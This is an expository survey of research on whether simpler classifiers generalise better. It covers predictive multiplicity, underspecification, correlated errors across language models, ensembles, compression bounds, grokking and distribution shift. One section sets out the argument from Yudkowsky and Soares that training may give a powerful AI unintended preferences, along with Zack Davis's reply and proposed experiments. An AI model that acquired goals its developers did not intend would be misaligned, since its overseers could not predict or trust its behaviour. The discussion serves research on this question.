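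The experiments on real data used eight datasets from three studies of reoffending in the United States, with between 5,380 and 114,522 records. The classifiers were linear rules with about 20 features, such as age and number of previous offences. An optimisation program searched for the rival that agreed least with the baseline. For each person, it also searched for the most accurate rule that would reverse that person's prediction.

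When rival classifiers were allowed up to one percentage point more training error than the baseline, ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction at least one rival changes, ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets. In a dataset used to predict rearrest, it was 44%, and a single rival changed 17% of the predictions. On people held out of training, that rival still disagreed with the baseline 15.1% of the time, although its error was only 1.1 points higher. In a dataset on violent reoffending, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

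By the standards of learning theory, these classifiers are simple and generalise well. The baseline for rearrest had a training error of 32.7% and a test error of 33.4%. A gap this small means that the training error is a fair guide to the overall error rate, but a large share of individual labels can still depend on an arbitrary choice.

Classifiers that fit about equally well can disagree more when their error rates are high. Two classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error plus ε. This limit is 66.4% for the rearrest data, but it would be 3% for a baseline with 1% error.

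Ambiguity is a severe test because a label counts as ambiguous if even one rival classifier disagrees. If the measure covered unseen numbers, the two-exception rules would make all 94 ambiguous, although 98% of those rules agree on each one. Marx and colleagues also compared 1,100 classifiers obtained by varying the complexity penalties in an ordinary statistical package. Among these, ambiguity was 10% instead of 44%, and discrepancy was 7% instead of 17%. The higher figures show how much the data leave undetermined, and the lower ones are closer to what an analyst might get by trying a range of standard settings.

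These measures miss some conflicts between models, because models with identical yes-or-no answers can give the same person different risk estimates (*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, 2022). A judge or lender who acts on the estimate itself could treat that person differently depending on the model.

### Underspecification

This problem can arise even when an analyst isn't searching for rival classifiers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They retrained models while changing only details developers normally treat as unimportant, such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training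 examples.

One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from early data. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Yet about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case, and less than 5% in the second. The two settings are equally complex, so a preference for simplicity would not help choose between them.

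D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from one pretrained starting point. They tested both groups on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Network and test images | Average error | Average disagreement between two copies |
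|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% |

The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly identical accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but any two copies classified about one picture in six differently. On heavily pixelated pictures, the standard deviation of their accuracy rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

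D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with language. They pretrained BERT, Google's 2018 language model, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. But the correlation between how strongly a model associated professions with women and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

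Linear models were affected too. The team built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from the genetic data of British volunteers, each using a different choice among closely correlated genetic variants. The predictors did about equally well on other British volunteers, but their performance varied much more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

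These networks are several generations old, and the figures don't measure current systems. BiT's lower disagreement could suggest that larger models trained on more data are less arbitrary. But all 30 copies came from the same pretrained network, so the experiment left out any variation between pretraining runs.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

If disagreement shows where a classifier's answers are arbitrary, it might also show how often they are wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, tested this by training two neural networks of the same design with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, and counting how often the networks disagreed on new, unlabelled images. The disagreement rate was close to the error rate, although two networks with the same error rate can in principle disagree at any rate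 from zero to twice that.

The table shows their averages for networks that learned to classify small pictures from 10,000 examples.

| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training examples | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training examples and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. On inputs that 80% of training runs label a plus, two runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If the runs are calibrated, 80% of those inputs really are pluses. A typical run then mislabels 20% of the true pluses and 80% of the true minuses, so its error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The same calculation works for every other level of agreement, so the averages over all inputs match as well.

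Disagreement is still not an exact guide to error on a single input. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had earlier reported the match for networks trained on separate datasets. They found that disagreement was higher than error on many inputs and lower on many others, and that the differences roughly cancelled out.

The explanation also depends on calibration, which nobody can check without labels. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) call the method circular, because someone who has those labels could use them to measure the error directly. They trained 25 networks on the same kind of small pictures and found that calibration worsened as disagreement increased, even on test pictures from the original source, and was worse still on a collection that included pictures from elsewhere. But error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement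 in their tests, so disagreement could help a user decide which inputs a person should check.

Reading disagreement as an error rate can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. In D'Amour and colleagues' ImageNet results, disagreement between copies of ResNet-50 was only two-thirds of their error rate, and for BiT it was 6.4%, less than half the error rate. The shared starting point may have made the BiT copies too similar, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement matched error in many of their tests of pretrained networks, including some on a new style of picture.

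### Shared errors

Classifiers that agree may all be making the same mistake, which can happen when they share a bias toward simple rules. If the correct rule is V, every learner biased toward "even" will give 26 the same wrong label, and training a hundred of them with different seeds will not reveal the error.

Large language models share many errors, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. For a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

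Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two accurate models that both gave the correct answer would then be marked wrong. But Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when they compared 20 models' ratings of how well résumés matched job descriptions with human ratings.

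Newer studies also find that different models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. For each pair of models, the errors had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, although some answers may have been in the training data. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 questions about the features of writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%), so unanimity did not guarantee a correct answer.

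Averaging more estimates helps less when their errors are correlated. By a standard formula, if the errors of N estimates have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent estimates would. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, thirty estimates are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more never raises this above 1.7. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a figure of about 1.4 independent estimates for ten copies of the same model in a simulated prediction market.

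Comparing copies of a classifier that differ only in their random seeds can show which answers depend on the seed, but it can't test anything the copies have in common. Agreement between classifiers is therefore stronger evidence when they have different training data and inductive biases.

### Averaging many classifiers

An ensemble combines several classifiers, for example by majority vote. Suppose 70% of training runs produce a classifier that labels a certain picture "cat", and the rest produce one that labels it "dog". Classifiers from two single runs disagree about the picture 42% of the time. A majority vote of 25 runs gives "cat" 98% of the time, so two separate votes disagree only 3.4% of the time. The ensemble's answer therefore depends much less on which random seeds the developer used than a single classifier's does.

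Yet the ensemble takes far more bits to describe. If one network takes 16 billion bits to store, 25 networks take 400 billion. The ensemble's complexity per example is then 25 times that of a single network, and its total complexity exceeds that of the simplest classifier that fits by a wider margin. Under the plain heuristic, we would trust the ensemble less than any of its members, even though it is less arbitrary than they are.

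Measuring description length given the data does not solve this problem at first. Given D and the training program, reproducing one run takes a 32-bit seed, and reproducing a vote of 25 runs takes 800 bits of seeds. But a vote of all 2³² possible runs needs no seed. Its description is "run the program with every seed and take the majority", which can be shorter than the description of a single run. The calculation would take impractically long, but the example shows that an enormous classifier can contain no free bits.

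PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average error of many classifiers, and they handle ensembles better than the Occam bound does because they don't depend on the total length of the members' descriptions. When a majority vote on a two-label problem is wrong, at least half of the members (by weight) must be wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice the members' average error.

Ensembles can also give better-calibrated probabilities. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, calibration error fell from 0.45 for an ensemble of two networks with different starting weights to 0.28 for five networks and 0.10 for 100.

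Voting removes only the errors that vary between members. If the picture shows a dog, 70% of the single runs are wrong, but the vote of 25 runs is wrong 98% of the time. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) makes the general point that combining judges helps more when their errors are less correlated.

Voting did not help in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since the models were not equally good and nobody could have identified the best one without the answers. But it shows that a vote may be worse than a good single classifier when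 that classifier is known.

### Do many different designs fit the same training?

A dispute about advanced AI also concerns how much training leaves undetermined. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. On this view, many different internal designs would behave properly in training, and most of them are not what the developers intended. They also suggest that two separate training runs could give a powerful AI different preferences.

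The writer Zack Davis objects that "many designs fit" does not imply "anything could result", because learning methods do not pick at random from everything that fits. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and simple functions tend to correspond to larger regions of possible settings, so training is more likely to find them. In the number puzzle, half of all the classifiers that fit the examples label 26 as a minus, but a learner that favours short rules will almost never do so. If counting alone determined the result, it would be hard to explain why training produces useful language models.

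Davis does not conclude that advanced AI is safe, or that a better version of the counting argument must fail. He thinks the more serious danger is that developers don't know which behaviour their data and rewards imply. In that case, a system might reliably learn the wrong thing, and retraining it would give the same result.

Defenders of the book's argument reply that the simplest function that fits the data may still be one nobody intended, and may look strange to people who have not noticed the regularity behind it. They also doubt that a bias towards simplicity is strong enough to remove the problem. The first reply is sound, but it replaces the counting argument, that the data do not determine the result, with a different one, that developers cannot predict the result because they do not understand their data.

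Researchers could distinguish between these two by training the same system many times on the same data with different seeds, then testing it on inputs where the intended rule and its rivals give different answers. If the runs disagree, the data and the learning method do not determine the behaviour, as the counting argument implies. If nearly all the runs agree on an unintended answer, Davis's explanation is better, although the developers still have a system they did not want. Agreement on the intended answer would count against both worries for inputs of that kind. Davis's view also implies that people who study the data and the learning method should be able to predict the outcome before training, so successful predictions would support it.

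The evidence so far is mixed. Davis cites a 2018 finding by Felix Draxler and colleagues that separately trained networks are connected by paths of settings that all have low error. He also cites a 2022 finding by Luca Moschella and colleagues that separately trained networks can learn internal representations so similar that one network can reuse another's without further training. Neither result shows that the networks would give the same labels to unusual inputs. Language models from different companies also share errors, which suggests that training has fairly regular results. But D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on half of the ObjectNet pictures, and their versions of BERT relied on gender to very different degrees.

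These experiments all concern labels, forecasts or internal representations. They do not show how much the preferences of a highly capable AI would vary between training runs. Two systems could agree on almost every ordinary question and still differ in the few cases where their preferences matter.

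## What experiments found about complexity and error

The Occam bound limits how large a classifier's error can be, but the true error may be far below the limit. Only experiments can show whether complexity predicts the errors of the classifiers people train. The results depend on how the experimenter measured complexity, since nobody can compute K(c) exactly. They also depend on whether the classifiers had the same training error. Larger classifiers usually fit their training data better, so if size and fit change together, either could explain a difference in error on new inputs.

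### Rules that use one attribute

Many early experiments used decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 50. Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which gives the label. Researchers usually measured a tree's complexity by counting its leaves or its nodes (questions and leaves together).

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, compared trees from C4, a leading tree-building program of the time, with rules that look at a single attribute. His program, 1R, makes one rule for each attribute and keeps the rule with the fewest training errors. He trained both programs on two-thirds of each of 16 datasets, tested them on the remaining third, and repeated this 25 times with different random splits.

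C4 was more accurate than 1R on every dataset, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Much of that difference came from two datasets: chess positions, where 1R was right 67.6% of the time and C4 99.2%, and soybeans, where 1R was right 81.0% of the time and C4 97.5%. On the other 14 datasets, the average difference was 3.1 points. C4's trees had an average maximum depth of 6.6 questions, but classifying a typical example took only 2.3.

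Holte concluded that anyone who uses a complex rule should be able to show a corresponding gain in accuracy. This is sensible advice, but his experiment doesn't test the heuristic directly, because he did not compare rules and trees that had the same training error. Extra complexity improved accuracy only a little on most of these datasets, but a great deal on two.

Holte's measure of simplicity, the number of attributes a rule uses, also misses some kinds of complexity. A rule based on patients' names could label every training example correctly and be useless for new patients. It uses one attribute, like every other 1R rule, but its description is long because it needs an entry for each patient. Holte deleted attributes of this kind from two datasets by hand.

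Holte also reprints results from Wray Buntine and Tim Niblett that seem to support the heuristic more strongly. They compared four ways of building decision trees on 12 datasets. When the methods are sorted from lowest to highest error on each dataset, the number of leaves rises or stays level in 33 of the 36 steps from one method to the next. On congressional voting records, for example, the best method had an error rate of 4.5% with about 5 leaves, and the worst had 15.6% with about 23.

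However, a method that picks uninformative questions needs more of them to separate the training examples, and it will probably also do worse on new examples. The extra leaves could then result from bad questions rather than cause the errors. Testing which explanation is right requires changing the size of a tree without changing how well it fits the training examples.

### Larger trees with the same training record

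Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, did this with trees from C4.5, a version of the same program. C4.5 stops adding questions to a tree once it fits the training data well enough, so large regions can have a label but no training examples. Webb wrote a program that relabels some of these regions.

In Webb's example, each input has two measurements, A and B. Of the ten training examples, the three with A at most 5 are pluses and the other seven are minuses. C4.5 splits the data on whether A is at most 5 and then stops. No training example has both A at most 5 and B above 5, but the tree labels that region plus, even though all five examples with B above 5 are minuses. Webb's program scores the evidence for a label as (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of relevant examples and P is the number of them with that label. Plus scores 4/5 (0.80)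 and minus scores 6/7 (0.86), so the program adds a branch that labels the empty region minus.

The new branches never change how the tree classifies a training example, so the larger tree has the same training error as the original. Webb tested both trees on 13 datasets, splitting each 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. He did this for C4.5's full trees and for its pruned trees, from which the program had removed branches that seemed unreliable. The table gives the average number of nodes and average error on new examples for four of the datasets.

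| Dataset | Full tree | Full tree, branches added | Pruned tree | Pruned tree, branches added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating | 118 nodes, 17.8% | 178 nodes, 17.0% | 51 nodes, 15.9% | 78 nodes, 15.4% |
| Diabetes | 165 nodes, 29.8% | 239 nodes, 28.7% | 112 nodes, 27.8% | 164 nodes, 27.2% |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 67 nodes, 27.2% | 100 nodes, 25.6% | 45 nodes, 25.9% | 68 nodes, 25.2% |
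| Hypothyroid | 29 nodes, 0.49% | 48 nodes, 0.54% | 24 nodes, 0.49% | 37 nodes, 0.54% |

The added branches increased the number of nodes by about half in most cases. In 26 comparisons, error fell significantly in 15 and rose significantly in two, both on the hypothyroid data. The gains were small, at most 1.6 points. The comparisons are also not fully independent, since each dataset appears twice and three datasets describe the same patients. Still, the larger trees usually did a little better, which is the opposite of what the heuristic predicts.

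In the same figures, pruning also reduced error on nine of the 13 datasets, including by 2.0 points for diabetes. For that dataset, the full tree and the pruned tree with added branches are almost the same size, but their error rates differ by 2.6 points. Node count alone is therefore a poor guide to error. Pruning removes branches with weak support in the data, while Webb's program adds branches where the data support a different label.

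The larger trees are hardly more complex than the originals when measured by K(c | D). Webb's program derives every new branch from the original tree and the training set, so K(c | D) can rise by no more than about the length of that program, however many nodes it adds. The new branches contain none of the arbitrary choices found in the rule with exceptions at 26 and 31. In *Decision tree grafting*, a later account of the technique, Webb compares its effect to that of bagging, which trains many trees on resampled data and combines their predictions by voting, whereas grafting produces a single tree.

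Webb still recommended simple classifiers in many cases, but only because people can understand, communicate and use them more easily.

In *Exploring the Decision Forest* (1994), Murphy and Pazzani built every decision tree that fitted a given training set. According to Webb's summary of the results, the smallest trees were less accurate than slightly larger ones on several artificial problems. Murphy found in 1995 that a preference for small or larger trees worked well when it matched the size of tree that best described the target. The smallest trees also did better than the average tree that fitted the data when the data included irrelevant attributes. The heuristic should help in this case, because irrelevant attributes give a learner many more ways to fit the examples by luck.

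### The number of candidates

Domingos reviewed the theory and experiments in 1999 and concluded that what he called the "second razor", the claim that simpler classifiers make fewer errors, fails both as a universal principle and as a practical rule. He proposed that complexity only appears to cause error because complex classifiers usually come from longer searches, which are more likely to find a classifier that fits the training data by chance.

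In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos proposes a method that estimates a classifier's error from the search steps that led to it, so the same classifier can have different expected errors depending on how the learner found it. For example, if a rule fits 1,000 examples and the learner chose it from ten candidates, the union bound limits its error to 0.5% with 95% confidence. The limit rises to 1.7% if the learner chose the rule from a million candidates. Two versions of Domingos's method made a rule-learning program significantly more accurate.

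Later experiments with polynomial classifiers on 30 datasets supported his view that the number of candidate classifiers matters more than the complexity of the one chosen. They also showed that it is hard to vary the two separately, because a learner that allows longer descriptions usually has many more classifiers to try.

### Why counting parameters fails

An obvious measure of a neural network's complexity is its number of adjustable parameters, or weights. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that this number cannot explain why some networks do well on new inputs. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after replacing the correct labels with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but with random labels and ten classes, any classifier is wrong about 90% of the time on new pictures. Networks of the same design trained on the correct labels also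 fitted them perfectly, and they labelled most new pictures correctly.

The two kinds of network have the same number of weights and the same training error. Their VC dimension is also the same, because it is a property of the whole class of classifiers that the design can produce, so none of these quantities can predict which network will do well.

However, a network trained on random labels can have a longer shortest description than one trained on correct labels. Random labels in ten classes contain 3.3 bits each, so a network that fits all 50,000 training labels must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them. Correct labels depend on what the pictures show, so a network can fit them with a much shorter description. The number of weights limits how much information a network could store, while its compressed size is an estimate of how much it does store.

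As networks get larger, their error on new inputs often falls, then rises, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The rise tends to occur near the size at which a network can only just fit its training set. At that size, there may be very few ways to fit the examples, and those few may vary erratically between them. A much larger network has many ways to fit, and training can settle on a smoother one. Trusting networks less for having more parameters is therefore reasonable where error is rising, but mistaken past the peak, where error falls as networks grow.

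Alicia Curth and colleagues have suggested that the second fall in error is no longer an exception when complexity is measured by a model's effective number of parameters instead of its raw parameter count. They estimate the effective number from how the model weights the training examples when it makes a prediction. A model that relies heavily on a few examples gets a higher count than one that averages over many.

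In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that double descent and the harmless fitting of noise also occur in much simpler models, and that existing theory can explain them. In his account, a learner can allow a very large range of classifiers as long as it favors simple ones. Unlike a limit on the number of parameters, this preference leaves complicated classifiers available if the data require them.

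### From a compressed network to an error ceiling

Suppose a network has a million weights of 32 bits each, so it takes 32 million bits to store, and its developers have 50,000 labelled pictures in ten classes. The noisy version of the Occam bound, a compression bound, would then allow a gap of almost 1,500 percentage points between training error and true error, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 100 points.

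The developers can get a better bound by planning for compression. Before looking at the data, they use a random number generator to fix the starting weights and 1,000 directions in which the weights may move together. Training then adjusts only one number for each direction. Afterwards they round each number to one of 16 fixed values, which takes 4 bits, so the network's description is 4,000 bits long, plus about 24 bits to state its length. Anyone with the generator and those bits can rebuild all one million weights.

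Rounding may change some of the network's labels, so the developers measure the training error again. Suppose it is 20%. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound allows a gap of 16.7 points, so the true error is at most 36.7%. This guarantee is useful even though the network still has a million weights, because random guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

The developers also have to balance the two parts of the bound. If they allow only 100 directions, the description shrinks to about 400 bits and the gap to about 5 points, but the network may no longer fit the data. Allowing more directions can improve the fit, but it lengthens the description and widens the gap.

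Sanae Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to large language models in 2024, producing what *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) describes as the first informative bounds for such models. Lotfi's group also restricted training so that the models would compress well. Their bounds limit a model's average loss when it predicts text from the same source as its training data, but not how often its statements are false.

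In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues gave bounds for language models whose developers increase the training text in proportion to the number of parameters. As these models grow, the ratio of parameters to text stays the same, while two other terms in the bound, which reflect the variability of the loss and the damage done by rounding the weights, become smaller. Larger models can therefore have better guarantees than smaller ones. This agrees with the ratio reading of the heuristic, which compares complexity with the amount of data, and contradicts any rule based on size alone.

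### Changing a network's preference for simple functions

Bounds of this kind show that some networks have short descriptions, but not that a preference for short descriptions is why networks do well. Earlier researchers had found such a preference but could not change it much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their performance.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied networks that label all 128 strings of seven bits. Each possible labelling, or function, is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2¹²⁸ of them. They measured a function's complexity with a method related to file compression, which gives low values to strings with repeated patterns.

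In one experiment, researchers repeatedly set the weights of an untrained network at random and recorded which function it computed. Over 100 million trials, simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. In networks with tanh units, a common type, this preference was strong when the random weights had a small spread and weaker when the spread was large, even though the network's design and number of weights stayed the same.

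The researchers then trained networks with each spread on 64 of the strings until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the target was simple, the networks with the strong preference made far fewer errors. As the target became more complex, the difference shrank, and for very complex targets both kinds did badly. A learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training set did no better than chance on any target.

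The preference for simple functions has to be very strong to be useful, because complex functions are so numerous. In the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, yet those networks usually ended up with functions more complex than the target. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, simple and complex functions are equally likely in total. If it reduces that probability by only 45%, functions that are 100 bits more complex are about 14,000 times as likely in total.

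Mingard and colleagues found that the strongly biased networks' preference for simple functions nearly balanced the growth in the number of functions with complexity. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the version published in *Nature Communications* in January 2025, describes the balance as exact.

They also used this account to predict the results of training. A function that is wrong on 10% of the inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. They multiplied such chances by how often each level of complexity appears in untrained networks to forecast the complexity of trained ones. The forecasts matched the main pattern in 1,000 training runs for several targets and training set sizes, which is a stronger test than a correlation observed afterwards.

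Another of their experiments discarded every function above a complexity cap. With 100 training examples, learners usually couldn't fit the data if the cap was below the target's complexity, and they made the fewest errors when the cap matched it. As the cap rose further, the error of the learner without any preference grew roughly linearly, as the union bound would suggest. The error of the strongly biased network barely changed, because it rarely chose complex functions anyway. A limit on complexity is thus most useful for a learner that doesn't already prefer simple classifiers.

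The same pattern appeared with real pictures. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. A larger spread of starting weights made complex functions more likely and increased the error on new pictures. Giving a quarter or half of the digits wrong labels made the target more complex and reduced the advantage of networks strongly biased toward simple functions. These experiments used a different measure of complexity, which estimates how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed around the data. The networks were also too large for the researchers to repeat their full calculation, so this evidence is less direct.

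Mingard and colleagues think that systems such as GPT-4 probably benefit from many biases besides a preference for simplicity, and that this preference does not explain why one successful design outperforms another. They also could not make the preference much stronger than usual, so their results don't show whether a stronger one would help or harm.

### From memorising to generalising

A single network's complexity can also change during training. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and makes many errors on new ones. After thousands more steps with almost no training error, it begins to label new examples correctly.

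DeMoss and colleagues measured complexity during this change in networks that learned arithmetic with remainders. For multiplication, the correct answer is the remainder after dividing the product by 113, so the answer to 50 × 4 is 87. There are 12,769 such problems for the numbers 0 to 112, and the researchers trained the network on the answers to 20% of them.

Compressing a network's weight file directly reveals almost nothing about the network's complexity, because most of the file is random noise left over from the starting weights and from training. The researchers therefore simplified each network first, replacing its tables of weights with simpler approximations and rounding the numbers. They then checked that the loss on the training data had changed by less than a fixed amount. A search program looked for the settings that gave the smallest compressed file. The resulting files were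 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by cruder methods.

In networks trained with regularisation, measured complexity rose while the networks memorised the examples and fell as they began to answer new problems correctly. Without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised. The rise and fall appeared at several levels of permitted change in the loss, but it depended on good compression. When the researchers used rounding alone, their estimates were about twice as large, and for some networks the pattern disappeared.

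Training error was close to zero both before and after the change, so the comparison fits the heuristic well. With the same data and the same fit, the same network made fewer errors on unseen data when it was simpler. Low complexity would not have been enough without a good fit. Early in training, before the network had memorised anything, its measured complexity was also lower than at the peak, but its answers were wrong.

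The compressed sizes were still far too large for a guarantee. With about 2,550 training examples, the noisy Occam bound is below 100% only if the description is shorter than about 7,400 bits (less than a kilobyte). The network's main layer alone has nearly 200,000 weights. DeMoss and colleagues report that none of their networks reached an informative bound, even after the networks' answers became perfect.

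In Python, the rule itself is `x*y%113`, which takes 64 bits with its line break. The ceiling on its error after 2,550 correct answers is 1.9%. The network's compressed size may be larger than the rule's partly because networks represent arithmetic inefficiently and partly because the compression method is limited. Compressed size was therefore a very poor estimate of K(c), though it was a good guide to changes within one training run.

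*Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that learning is a form of compression, based on networks whose weights can take only two values. A fall in complexity during training supports the heuristic only if error on new inputs also falls.

### Prediction across model families

Most of these comparisons stay within one family of models. DeMoss and colleagues compare a network with itself at different times, and Webb compares C4.5 trees with enlarged copies of the same trees. Within a family, the measurement method overestimates every model's complexity by roughly the same number of bits, so differences between the estimates can still be informative. This no longer holds between families. A count of 50 nodes and a compressed size of 100,000 bits have no common scale, and expressing both in bits helps only partly,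 because a code that suits trees may be wasteful for networks.

In 2019 Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers of related designs, varying settings such as depth, width and learning rate. They tested over 40 measures of complexity to see which ranked the networks correctly by generalisation gap. Several measures based on the size of the weights did poorly, and some ranked the networks in the wrong order. Measures of flatness, meaning how much the weights can change without spoiling the fit, were among the best. Flatness is related to description length, because weights that tolerate large changes can be written with fewer digits.

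Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected in 2020 that averages over so many networks can hide failures. A measure might rank networks correctly when only their width changes and incorrectly when only their depth changes. Its average would still look good if most of the comparisons involved width. They therefore judged each measure by the kind of change on which it performed worst, and none did better than chance.

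A complexity measure with a good average record is most useful for choosing between classifiers that differ in a way researchers have already tested. If two networks have the same design, data and training error, a smaller compressed size is reasonable evidence for trusting the network that has it. Compressed size is much weaker evidence for choosing between a network and a decision tree. Testing both on a few hundred fresh examples would usually be more informative than comparing their sizes.

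### Correlation and cause

Even a reliable correlation between complexity and error does not show that reducing complexity would reduce error. In DeMoss and colleagues' experiments, regularization might have lowered complexity and improved the answers independently. They argue that falling complexity is the central mechanism in grokking, and that earlier explanations, such as shrinking weights, describe particular ways a network can become simple. Their evidence is compatible with this, but complexity and error fell at about the same time, so the timing alone doesn't show which caused the other.

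Experiments that deliberately change complexity are more informative. Webb added branches and showed that more nodes need not increase error. Mingard and colleagues changed the starting weights, and their results suggest that weakening a network's preference for simple functions does increase error on simple targets. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a larger spread of starting weights also pushes a network towards chaotic behaviour and may affect training in other ways. But they also successfully forecast the complexity of trained networks, which makes those other effects a less likely explanation of the main result.

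The experiment with a cap changes the permitted complexity most directly, but it does not settle Domingos's question about the number of candidates. Raising the cap by one bit roughly doubles the number of functions the learner can choose from, so both quantities rise together. An experimenter could hold the number of candidates fixed by replacing all the functions below the cap with the same number of randomly chosen functions. But with a low cap, these would almost never include one that fitted 100 examples, as with the coin-toss tables described earlier.

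## When new inputs differ from the training data

Suppose a learner receives 10,000 numbers between 1 and 100, each correctly labelled as even or odd, and must then label numbers between 1,000 and 2,000. The correct rule fits the examples, but so does a rule that labels numbers up to 100 correctly and every larger number incorrectly.

The Occam bound does not exclude the reversing rule because it only limits error on inputs from the same source as the training examples. Its proof starts from the fact that a classifier with an error rate of e on such inputs fits n examples with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For the reversing rule this rate is zero, so the rule is certain to fit however large n is. The bound still holds for numbers up to 100 but does not apply to larger ones. A held-out test has the same weakness if its numbers also come from 1 to 100.

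A weaker guarantee still holds after a mild shift. If no input is more than C times as likely in use as it was in training, a classifier's error rate can grow by a factor of at most C. With C = 5, the 1.7% ceiling for a 20-bit classifier and 1,000 examples becomes 8.5%. But if some inputs that occur in use never occur in the training source, no finite C is large enough, and this bound doesn't apply.

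### Why new inputs often come from elsewhere

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, suspects that the assumption that training data and new inputs come from the same source is wrong more often than right. One reason is that populations change. His example uses records of 92,258 customers with two-year personal loans taken out from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained a simple linear rule and a decision tree on half of the first 5,000 customers, then tested both on other customers up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its advantage began to fade around the 40,000th customer.

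A bank can't be sure that a loan is good until the two years are over. By the time it knew the outcomes for the first 5,000 customers, it would be deciding on roughly the 40,000th. The bank would therefore start using the tree just as the tree's advantage was disappearing.

Training sets can also be unrepresentative from the start. A hospital's records cover only the people who sought treatment there, and patients at another clinic may differ in age or how ill they are. Banks have repayment records only for applicants they lent to, so a classifier meant for all applicants has to learn from those accepted under an earlier rule.

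Hand concludes that small differences in accuracy between classifiers deserve little weight. He also argues that the broad features of a population are more likely to persist than the fine details that only a complex classifier captures. This second argument is a reason to trust simple classifiers under distribution shift, and it doesn't depend on the Occam bound. But the loan data support it only weakly, because they come from one bank and show the tree losing its advantage but not falling clearly behind.

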